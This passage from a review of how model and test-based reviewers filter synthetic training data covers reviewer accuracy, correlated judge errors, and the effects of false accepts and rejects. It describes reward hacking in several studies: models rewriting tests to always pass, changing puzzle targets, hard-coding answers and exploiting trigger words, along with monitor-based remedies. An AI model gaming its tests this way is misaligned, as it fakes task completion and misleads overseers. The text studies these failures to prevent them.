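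Mathematical proofs are a more favourable case for small reviewers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured balanced accuracies from 76.6% for the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and described the gap as relatively small. It may not be small for training data, because the smaller models' errors were disproportionately false accepts. If both models accepted 90% of sound proofs, these accuracies would mean that Qwen accepted about 37% of flawed proofs and Gemini about 15%. If 30% of the generator's proofs were flawed, flawed proofs would then make up 15% of those Qwen accepted and 6.5% of those Gemini accepted. One choice of prompt also cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, more than the gap between the best and worst models.

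### A better writer that selected no better than chance

In a 2024 experiment, Feng and colleagues found a case where the stronger model was the worse reviewer. They used about 307,000 English news articles with professionally written summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, now an old model, on an eighth of these, then had it summarise every article. They also fine-tuned a Llama-3 model, which wrote better summaries as measured by Rouge-1, a score for how many words a summary shares with the human-written one.

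The team then used each model to select from Llama-2's summaries. They calculated each summary's *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, instead of asking for a written judgment. They kept the 12.5%, 25% or 50% of summaries with the lowest perplexity and fine-tuned Llama-2 on them.

Students trained on Llama-3's selection did about as well as students trained on a random selection. Those trained on Llama-2's own selection did better than the generator. The best results came from keeping the summaries that overlapped most with the human ones. A student trained on an eighth of the generated summaries, chosen that way, did better than one trained on the full set of human summaries.

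Feng and colleagues offer two reasons: Llama-2 tends to pick summaries that are easy to learn from, so a student learns more from a small amount of data, and Llama-2 also generated the summaries, so they are less correlated with Llama-3's judgment. In their theory, the breakdown point depends on how well the generator and the reviewer each match the truth and on how they relate to each other, so the reviewer's quality alone doesn't determine it. They adapted the breakdown point to Rouge scores and calculated it for each selector before training. Selectors with higher values produced better students.

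Feng and colleagues argue that a student could overtake the generator because the pool contained many articles the generator had not trained on. Random selection drew on the same pool, however, so Llama-2's advantage over random selection must come from which articles and summaries it kept. The pool also included the articles used to fine-tune the generator. The generator's summaries of those articles may have been especially close to the human ones, and Llama-2 may have assigned them especially high probability.

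This result does not necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that resemblance between generator and reviewer does harm, because the two reviews measured different things. Low perplexity under Llama-3 means that Llama-3 might have written the summary in much the same words. Selecting for it can therefore reject a sound summary in Llama-2's style and accept one with a wrong date in an otherwise ordinary sentence. Llama-3 did not check the summaries against the articles, so the experiment is good evidence against choosing data by a stronger model's perplexity but only weak evidence about reviewers that apply written criteria.

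### Giving the reviewer the answer

A reviewer's own ability to solve problems should matter less when it has a reference answer. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find the step at which a mathematical solution went wrong, giving it the problem, a correct derivation and the final answer. In a trial on 200 solutions with known labels, it named the exact faulty step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and came within one step in 94. It cleared 97 of the 100 sound ones. The problems came from two older mathematics benchmarks that Opus 5.5 could probably solve unaided, and the trial did not test it without the reference, so it is unclear how much the reference helped.

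A reviewer doesn't always follow the reference it receives. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to mark according to the reference when researchers replaced it with an answer that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. Overriding the reference can occasionally be useful in a data pipeline, since some references are wrong and the reviewer may save a good example. It is harmful when the reference is more up to date than the reviewer. If the legislature amended a section of the German Civil Code after the reviewer was trained, the reviewer could reject correct answers based on the new text and accept outdated ones.

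### Asking several reviewers

If no single model is a clearly better reviewer, a developer could use several and take a majority vote. Voting helps to the extent that the reviewers make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

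Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges, then converted the average correlation r into a number of effective votes for a panel of k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and as one vote if they always err together (r = 1). The average measured r was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

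All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The full panel scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but finding out which judge is best takes labelled data. On the main task, the best judge was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model much smaller than some of the others. GPT-4o did hardly better there than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

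The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose. But such items don't fully explain the shared errors. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and it had 1.99 on a separate test in which judges picked the better of two responses.

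Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, from about 0.44 to 0.39, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding, because Kohli measured whether two judges fail on the same items, whereas Lu and colleagues measured whether a reviewer accepts a related generator's mistakes. A developer may therefore catch more of the generator's errors by using a reviewer from another family, but adding a second and third reviewer helps little. Asking the judges to reason in writing before they answered raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

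*CARE* suggests that the judges' errors overlap because they may share a preference for long answers or a certain style. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* also lists overlapping training data and prompts as possible causes. Both papers propose ways of combining votes that account for the dependence between judges. The more standard methods that Kohli tried, such as weighting judges by their accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve.

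Newer models may differ more from one another, at least on longer tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they checked agents' work against written criteria. Their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes failed to notice skipped steps. These overlaps could still reflect a good deal of dependence, since two unrelated reviewers who were each wrong on 15% of items would share only about 8% of their combined errors by chance.

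### When the generator is already among the strongest

A developer who wants to improve on the best models' output has no stronger model to review it. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each raised a strong generator's accuracy by at most 10 points. On the language reasoning questions, both caught fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and the smaller model caught more than GPT-4o.

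A different model of similar strength can still correct some mistakes. *The Future of Facts* compared Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4, both set to reason briefly. When the two disagreed and one was right, it was more often Gemini on every dataset, but GPT-5.4 was right in a substantial minority of cases. On some questions they agreed and were both wrong, and a vote between them can't correct those mistakes. The benefit also shrinks as models improve. *SciTrue* (2026) describes adding Claude Fable 5 to a group of models that already included GPT-5.5, for a test on claims from scientific papers. The group's score rose from 95.6 to 96.2 on 352 pairs of claims, a difference of about two pairs. The paper links this small gain to the models becoming both stronger and more correlated.

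Strong generators often produce a right answer somewhere among several attempts. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, a perfect reviewer choosing from all the attempts by different agents would find a successful one for 98.9% of the tasks, according to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). Ordinary LLM judges can't make that choice reliably. They gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons, so part of the problem is that their scales are too coarse. Finer scoring might help them pick more of the successful attempts without a stronger model.

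Another option is to have the reviewer prove its verdict in a form that software can check. The reviewer then has to write a difficult proof, and capability matters a great deal. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) asked models to prove that 103 correct programs were correct and that 103 faulty programs were faulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved fewer programs, GPT-5-mini made more false claims, and both more often wrote proofs that failed the preliminary checks. The weaker models fell further behind in proving programs correct than in proving them faulty, so as reviewers they would lose many good examples.

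Where no such check exists, people have to supply some of the answers. Kohli cites a theoretical result that when a judge model is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction of its verdicts can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

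## Which faulty examples get accepted, and how much harm do they do?

Two accepted sets with the same precision can affect a student very differently. The good examples usually outweigh faulty ones that have nothing in common, but if the faulty ones share a pattern, the student can learn it. Whether they share one depends largely on why the reviewer accepted them.

### Why reviewers accept faulty examples

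Some candidates reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and crosses out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, but the same method would turn 26/63 into 2/3. A reviewer that compares only final answers will accept the candidate. Gupta and Joshi count this as a false accept if the developer wants valid reasoning as well as right answers. For training data the developer usually does, because the student learns to imitate every step of the response. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found such solutions across different models, datasets and decoding methods. Sampling more attempts per problem did not solve the problem, and extra attempts also give a model more chances to hit the right number by a wrong route. (A later section gives the rates for cheap models' data.)

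Other candidates contain a mistake that the reviewer could have found but didn't. A proof might divide both sides of an equation by x − y without ruling out that x equals y, then continue for two pages without another error. In a case study of proof checking, *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) attributes most false accepts to the reviewer's failure to notice an existing error. Confident wording can make this failure more likely. In a study by Tiwari and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi survey, a model was trained to earn high scores from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When the researchers rephrased its responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain had come from wording.

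The reviewer may also share the generator's mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of doing economic theory with AI agents, warns that a flawed lemma goes undetected if the proposing and checking agents both treat it as true. A numerical simulation run with only one random seed can fail in a similar way if that seed happens to support a false claim. Surviving several attempts at refutation is therefore evidence for a claim, but not proof.

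If the reviewer has no source for a claim, it can judge only whether the claim is plausible, as with the treaty dates in an earlier example. With a source, it can catch most such errors. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports a system that compared claims with reference values and regenerated those it flagged, this time with the reference value in the prompt. Of the molecular formulas, 22% were wrong at first. The system flagged 82% of the wrong ones, and 97% of its repairs worked, so the expected share of wrong formulas afterwards is

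0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.045

The measured share of wrong formulas was about 4%. If the system had discarded the flagged formulas instead of repairing them, and had discarded no correct ones, 4.8% of the rest would have been wrong. Nearly all the remaining errors are in formulas that the system did not flag, so better repairs would hardly reduce the share.

A fault can also lie outside the reviewer's criteria. Suppose coding examples are judged only on whether the program works and is easy to read. A program that builds a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed can meet both criteria, even though an attacker could type a command that deletes the data. Even a more capable reviewer will accept it if it keeps to the criteria. In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, also covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model was trained on medical questions using a strong judge that applied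 written criteria. Other judges, who compared answers without those criteria, preferred the model without this training on 78.4% of prompts. Formal proof checking has the same weakness. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Finally, a candidate can pass a test without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to write a function to find a number's largest divisor other than the number itself. The two tests it could see used 3 and 7, which are both prime, so the right answer was 1 each time, and the model wrote a function that always returns 1. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method. The paper distinguishes it from an ordinary bug, such as when a sensible sorting algorithm overlooks a boundary case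 that none of the visible tests covers. A test suite accepts both, but the buggy algorithm still gives a student an example of attempting the task, while the function that returns 1 gives it an example of ignoring the task and aiming at the test.

Faulty programs pass tests fairly often. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those turned out to be wrong on inspection. They also survey a study in which Rajan searched for incorrect patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Repeated attempts found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

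### How often model reviewers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based reviewers lean towards acceptance, but not always. The table gives error rates from their survey.

| Reviewer | Task | Faulty accepted | Good rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM (model not named) | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak LLM judge | Medical answers against written criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak LLM judge | Science answers against written criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |
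| AceMath-7B-RM | Calibration sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, come from Cai and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi do not name the model that did the reviewing, so a developer can learn little from the figures about any particular reviewer. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on the same problems.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two judges in the middle rows against a panel of frontier models rather than known answers. If the panel and the judge both missed a fault, the judge's verdict counted as correct. Human labels have a similar problem. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* found that many of the proofs the best models appeared to reject falsely contained real errors that the annotators had overlooked. A reviewer that accepts such a proof gets credit for a correct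 verdict, so its measured false accept rate may be too low.

AceMath-7B-RM errs in the opposite direction, by being too strict, according to figures in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Because it produces a score, the balance between its two kinds of error also depends on where the developer sets the cut-off. Gemini 3 Pro's review of generated pictures, described earlier, was another exception. Language models that write tests for code repairs instead of judging the repairs directly can also be too strict. Rajan found that 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair. Gupta and Joshi attribute the direction of the errors to what a check examines and who built it.

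A reviewer that leans towards acceptance can still reject more good candidates than it accepts faulty ones when good candidates outnumber faulty ones. If the generator writes 1,000 candidates and 300 are faulty, a reviewer with the MATH-500 error rates rejects about 113 of the good ones and accepts about 101 of the faulty ones, which then enter the training set.

Reviewers sometimes accept responses that contain no answer at all. Zhao and colleagues, also in the survey, gave LLM judges responses that contained only a single symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These judges are now old, and a generator that is trying to answer the question will rarely produce such responses. The weakness matters more when a generator learns from the reviewer's verdicts, because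 it can then discover what triggers acceptance.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction that matters most for the effect of these errors, between random and systematic ones. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is right or wrong, and *systematic* if it also depends on some property of the question or the response, such as a keyword or an output format. A reviewer that accepts a random fifth of all wrong answers can have the same false accept rate as one that accepts every wrong answer containing a certain word.

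They compared the two kinds in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new answers as it trains. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a computer can always calculate the right answer. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with checkers they had designed to make particular errors.

Moderate random errors by the checker delayed learning but hardly changed the models' final accuracy. The same was true when the checker rejected correct answers written in one common format, since the models learned to avoid that format and then improved normally. Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more damage. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave. Nearly every answer then earned a reward, so the models had little to learn from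 and their accuracy stopped rising.

Two other checkers accepted every response that contained a particular word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". Accuracy fell further with "python" because the models included the word by writing a short program and making up its output, whereas they could begin a response with "Certainly!" and still do the arithmetic correctly. For the sum above, which comes to 79.637, one model invented an output of −33.054.

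According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in these experiments tracked the product of how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much better than average its responses scored when they contained it. When the trigger worked only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it. The overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. In one comparison, errors spread unevenly around the right answer led to collapse, while symmetric errors at a strictly higher rate led only to a plateau. Collapse could also occur when the false accept rate was very low at the start of training.

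Natural reviewers can fail in the same way. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* found that model-based checkers were much more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers, but models in training learned to exploit the model-based checkers. In Zhao and colleagues' study, after a model trained against a vulnerable judge, 94.26% of its outputs were "Thought Process:".

A model cannot exploit every systematic error. The leaky tests in Zhang's study accept the same wrong programs each time. They inflated the reward during training, but the model never learned to produce more of those programs, and its accuracy on new problems did not change. In a study by Zhu and Kang, the wrong reference answers were mistakes that the model itself tended to make. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when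 all of them were.

Random errors can also do harm. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with controlled errors in the reward. Generating more answers per problem did not close the gap in accuracy, even though theory predicts that enough computation should. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. False accepts also tend to do more harm than false rejects. Rad and colleagues compared two checkers with the same gap (0.3) between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The student scored 20.8 when there were no errors, 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects, and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

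### What carries over to a fixed dataset

In supervised fine-tuning on accepted examples, unlike in these experiments, the reviewer finishes its work before training starts. The student therefore gets no reward for finding a trigger, and the false accept rate cannot climb towards 100% as it did in Egashira and colleagues' runs. The only faults in the student's training data are those the generator happened to write. Plateaus and collapses like those described above should therefore not occur in a single round of fine-tuning, but they become possible again if the developer also trains the generator on the reviewer's verdicts.

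The distinction between random and systematic errors still matters because systematic errors can leave accepted faults that are all of one kind, and these don't cancel out, as with the treaty dates. For example, the reviewer might catch every fault except answers that quote the output of a program nobody ran. If none of the good examples quotes program output, all the program output in the student's training data is invented.

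Reinforcement learning can also correct some bad habits that fine-tuning on a fixed set of accepted examples leaves in place. If a model invents program output and a sound checker marks the answers wrong, training makes that behaviour less likely. So the figures from reinforcement learning don't predict how many points a fine-tuned student will lose, but they give a good reason to look for patterns among the false accepts instead of just counting them.

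### Countdown-Code: 1.2% of the examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and colleagues, March 2026) tests how a small, consistent group of false accepts affects students that go through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It uses a number game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The model receives two Python files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with the test. It returns edited versions of both, so it can cheat by changing the test or the puzzle. The researchers can always detect this because they keep the original puzzle and check the answer against it separately.

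OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, with a prompt stating that only a passing test would earn a reward. The dataset kept the 15,599 whose test passed. The filter was therefore an execution check rather than a model reviewer, and o4-mini could rewrite the test. When it couldn't find a solution, it sometimes replaced the test with one that always passes. About 1.2% of the accepted solutions, or roughly 187, were hacks of this sort. With a precision of nearly 99%, the dataset was excellent by the usual measure.

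The students were eight open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, the team first trained them with reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning. The reward depended on the test the student could edit and on correct formatting. Two students, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the game.

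Those six models then trained on the 15,599 solutions before reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning alone, they almost never cheated on the game, so a developer who tested them then would have seen almost nothing wrong. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat within about 100 steps and reached rates of 80–90%, and over 96% in the final evaluation. They also got worse at solving the puzzles without cheating. The other four did not develop sustained cheating. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

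The fine-tuning data also affected how the models cheated. In one puzzle the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had trained on o4-mini's solutions, left the answer blank and rewrote the test so that it always passed. It cheated this way in almost every case. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, never rewrote the test. In this puzzle it calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

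Some of the hacking carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the team used GPT-5-nano to judge what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% before this training to 38% after both stages. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Most of these hacks hard-coded answers to the visible tests, a method that o4-mini's solutions had not demonstrated. Human annotators agreed with the judge only moderately to substantially, so the exact shares are less certain than the results on the number game.

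The team tested whether the proportion of hacks mattered by training three smaller student models on datasets each containing 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Cheating generally began later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% in all three cases. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when trained with 5% hacks, and at roughly 45–52% with 10% or 20%.

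The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that the proportion of hacks in the training data mattered more than their number. The model stayed below 20% after training on about 187 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but reached 80% after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can affect models of different sizes.

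The experiment is strong evidence that a dataset with high precision can prepare a student to behave badly later, but most of the damage appeared only when reinforcement learning rewarded the same loophole that the hacks had used. If later training has a sound reward, 187 hacks might do very little. The cheating was also so blatant that comparing the test file before and after would have caught most of it, as would a reviewer with both files and a criterion about changes to the test.

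The simplest remedy, removing every hack from the dataset, worked best. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the remaining examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the student solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning also worked fairly well. A strict instruction not to touch the test stopped the cheating, but honest performance also fell to zero.

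### When every accepted example is right

Removing every example labelled bad isn't always enough, partly because the labels can be wrong. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that dropping the responses a monitor flagged during reinforcement learning did not reliably prevent reward hacking, because the model could exploit the monitor's mistakes.

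*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning a student model on only good answers made it cheat more. The team gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with visible tests, one of which was always wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially. The prompt encouraged this, and the model did it 28% of the time. The team sampled ten responses per problem, used an LLM judge to select those that did not cheat, and inspected the selection by hand. They removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 honest solutions.

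They then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o-mini on these solutions. For the first, they kept the original prompt with each solution, and it cheated less afterwards, as one would expect. For the second, they replaced the prompt with one that did not encourage cheating, and it cheated more than the original model on new problems of the same kind.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. Half of the accepted responses mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the task was to find the largest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 10 when the largest was 30. The model's reasoning proposed returning the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but it then wrote a correct maximum function. A reviewer that checks only the code would be right to accept it. The original prompt contained an instruction that led to such reasoning, but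 the student is trained without that instruction, so it learns to reason about satisfying the tests without being asked.

This small study covered one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues say that the mechanism almost certainly does not explain why leading models hack rewards today. They did not train a student on the code without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation. When they trained other OpenAI models on the same data, GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a great deal to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after training with the original prompt. Because the effect reached different models, the team concluded that it did not come only from *subliminal learning* (covered two sections below), in which a student picks up another model's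 trait from data that show no readable trace of it.

The change of prompt resembles common practice, since generators often work from long instructions that the student never sees. In the German law project, for example, the prompt contained the statute and the rules for writing questions. Dropping such instructions is probably harmless. But if the generation prompt pressures the model to pass a check, as o4-mini's did in *Countdown-Code*, traces of that pressure can remain in responses whose answers are correct. To catch them, the reviewer would need to see the reasoning and have a criterion for judging it. Asked about such a filter, Azarbal predicted that halving the share of responses that mention the tests would reduce the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models.

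## Which good examples does a reviewer throw away?

False rejects add nothing wrong to the training set, but they can change its mix of good examples. The reviewer in the first worked example rejects 70 of the 700 good candidates, and the developer could replace them by generating about 11% more candidates. That restores the original mix only if the reviewer rejects good candidates at random. If it mostly rejects one kind, it will reject most of the new candidates of that kind too.

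Suppose that 600 of the 700 good candidates answer easy questions and 100 answer hard ones. Also suppose the reviewer rejects 0.6% of the easy ones and 49.0% of the hard ones, the rates from Gupta and Joshi given earlier. It then accepts 596 easy answers and 51 hard ones, and the share of hard questions among the good examples drops from 14% to 8%. Precision doesn't reflect this drop, because all 647 examples are correct.

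### Hard problems, unusual answers and rare topics

Even with a perfect reviewer, a pipeline loses the hard problems that the generator can't solve, as probably happened in the eigenvalue experiment. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) analyses repeated attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct at the problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. If it made one attempt per problem and solved the remaining 42% half the time, about two thirds of its correct answers would come from the problems it almost always solves, and almost none from the hardest 18%.

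Some filters also remove hard problems that have correct answers. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had a model write each problem with its answer, then solve the problem several times from scratch. They dropped the example if the most common answer differed from the original, assuming that the example was either wrongly labelled or too difficult. The vote doesn't distinguish between these cases. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* describes problems on which the model gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. A majority vote on these problems would throw out correct examples.

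A reviewer may also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. For example, a rule-based checker may fail to match "0.5" with "1/2". In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) took 226,000 mathematics answers that one widely used checker had marked wrong and asked two language models to compare them with the reference answers again. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct. This is the share of rejected answers that were good, not the false reject rate. A manual check of 200 of the answers that both models accepted found one mistake. Most of the checker's errors came from ordinary words in the answer or the reference, from formatting, or from notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35–58% on general science questions.

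A model that reviews answers can recognise different notations, but it can be biased in other ways. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares LLM judges with another scoring method on research-level mathematics. The judges were more likely than the other method to give a correct solution an above-average score if a model had written it, and less likely if a human had. Every candidate in a synthetic dataset comes from a model, so the finding suggests only by analogy that a reviewer may underrate correct candidates that don't read like typical model output.

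*QEDBENCH* (2026) describes judges that penalized a correct but unexpected response. The task was to prove a partly false statement about minimum spanning trees (networks that connect a set of points with the lowest total edge weight). Several strong models gave a counterexample, and the judges marked them down for not following the instruction. One judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, still gave 0.9 out of 1. On another problem with a false statement, nearly every judge gave 0.9 to invented proofs that human markers had scored 0. A pipeline that requires full marks would therefore discard the counterexample, but lowering the threshold to 0.9 would also admit the invented proofs.

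For rare topics, the closest evidence comes from filters on human-written web text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that filters for harmful content also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even more underrepresented. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics. A reviewer of synthetic data could have the same bias, but these studies did not test one.

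In reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes adapt to false rejects. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. But they point out that if a checker rejected every answer on one subject, the model would get no useful signal about that subject. A student trained on a fixed dataset can't adapt in either case, because it never sees the rejected examples.

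### The verification ceiling

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues studied these losses in detail in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*. They use the term *verification ceiling* for the limit that a synthetic reviewer's abilities place on the quality and variety of the accepted data. If a model writes both the solutions and their tests, a bug that no test covers gets into the dataset, and a mistaken test rejects a correct solution. A better generator doesn't remove this limit, because the student can't learn from its more inventive solutions if the tests reject them.

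In most of the experiments, the reviewer was a set of unit tests rather than a model's judgment. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, solutions and tests. The pipeline accepted a solution if the share of tests it passed reached a cut-off, normally 100%. The team then fine-tuned Cohere's Command 7B base model on 70,000 accepted examples, 70,000 public examples of competitive programming and some material unrelated to code. They trained with three random seeds per condition and averaged the results. They measured pass@1, the percentage of problems the fine-tuned model solves on its first attempt, on six benchmarks in four programming languages.

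The main comparisons between filters all used 70,000 synthetic examples, so a stricter filter didn't produce a smaller dataset. The differences between students come from which examples each filter kept.

The prompt for the basic tests contained only the problem and asked for at least three tests. The prompt for the richer tests also contained a solution and the basic tests, and asked for about eight tests of edge cases and neglected parts of the code. Students trained on solutions that passed the richer tests scored 3 points higher. Another prompt contained several solutions and asked for tests that some of them would fail, and these tests added 1 more point. Both richer sets usually had more tests too, so better tests may not explain the whole gain.

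The team required solutions to pass one, two, three or four tests, all written with the same prompt so that only the number varied. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the score by about 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. Command A, another Cohere model, rated the difficulty of the accepted problems, and the share it rated hard fell as the number of required tests rose.

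An example with invented rates shows how this can happen. Suppose a faulty solution passes any one test 30% of the time. A correct solution passes 90% of the time on an easy problem but only 70% on a hard one, because the model writes more mistaken tests for hard problems. If the tests err independently, the acceptance rates are as follows.

| Tests required | Faulty solutions accepted | Correct easy solutions accepted | Correct hard solutions accepted |
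|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 9% | 81% | 49% |
| 3 | 3% | 73% | 34% |
| 4 | 1% | 66% | 24% |

The second test removes most of the faulty solutions that passed the first. Few faulty solutions remain for the third and fourth tests to remove, but these tests still remove correct ones, especially for hard problems.

The team also measured the value of hard problems directly by comparing two datasets, each with 40% medium problems. The rest of the first dataset was 40% hard and 20% easy problems, while the rest of the second was 20% hard and 40% easy. The student trained on more hard problems scored 6 points higher, a bigger difference than any between the filters. To find enough hard examples, the team had to accept solutions that passed only 60% of their tests, so many of these solutions may have contained errors.

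In other experiments too, cut-offs of 60–80% gave better students than 100% in most of the languages. Gureja and colleagues report a gain of 2 to 4 points, a range that also covers their experiments with LLM judges. The benefit depended on strong tests; passing most of a weak set is little evidence that a program works. On LBPP, a benchmark designed to be harder than similar ones, a 70% cut-off raised the score by 1 point with the richer tests but lowered it by 0.5 points with the basic ones.

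A human check suggests why a strict cut-off does so much harm. Programming experts reviewed the basic tests for 300 Python solutions and judged only 21% of the test sets both correct and complete. Of the solutions that had failed the basic tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Solutions that passed the basic tests were not much more likely to pass the experts' tests than those that failed, and agreement between the two sets of tests was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

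Training on correct solutions still helped. For about 41,000 examples, the team trained one student on solutions that passed the tests and another on solutions to the same problems that failed them, and the first scored 3 points higher. The contrast was extreme, since the passing solutions passed 85% of their tests on average and the failing ones 5%. The result is good evidence for removing badly broken code, but it doesn't show what to do with a solution that fails one test in eight.

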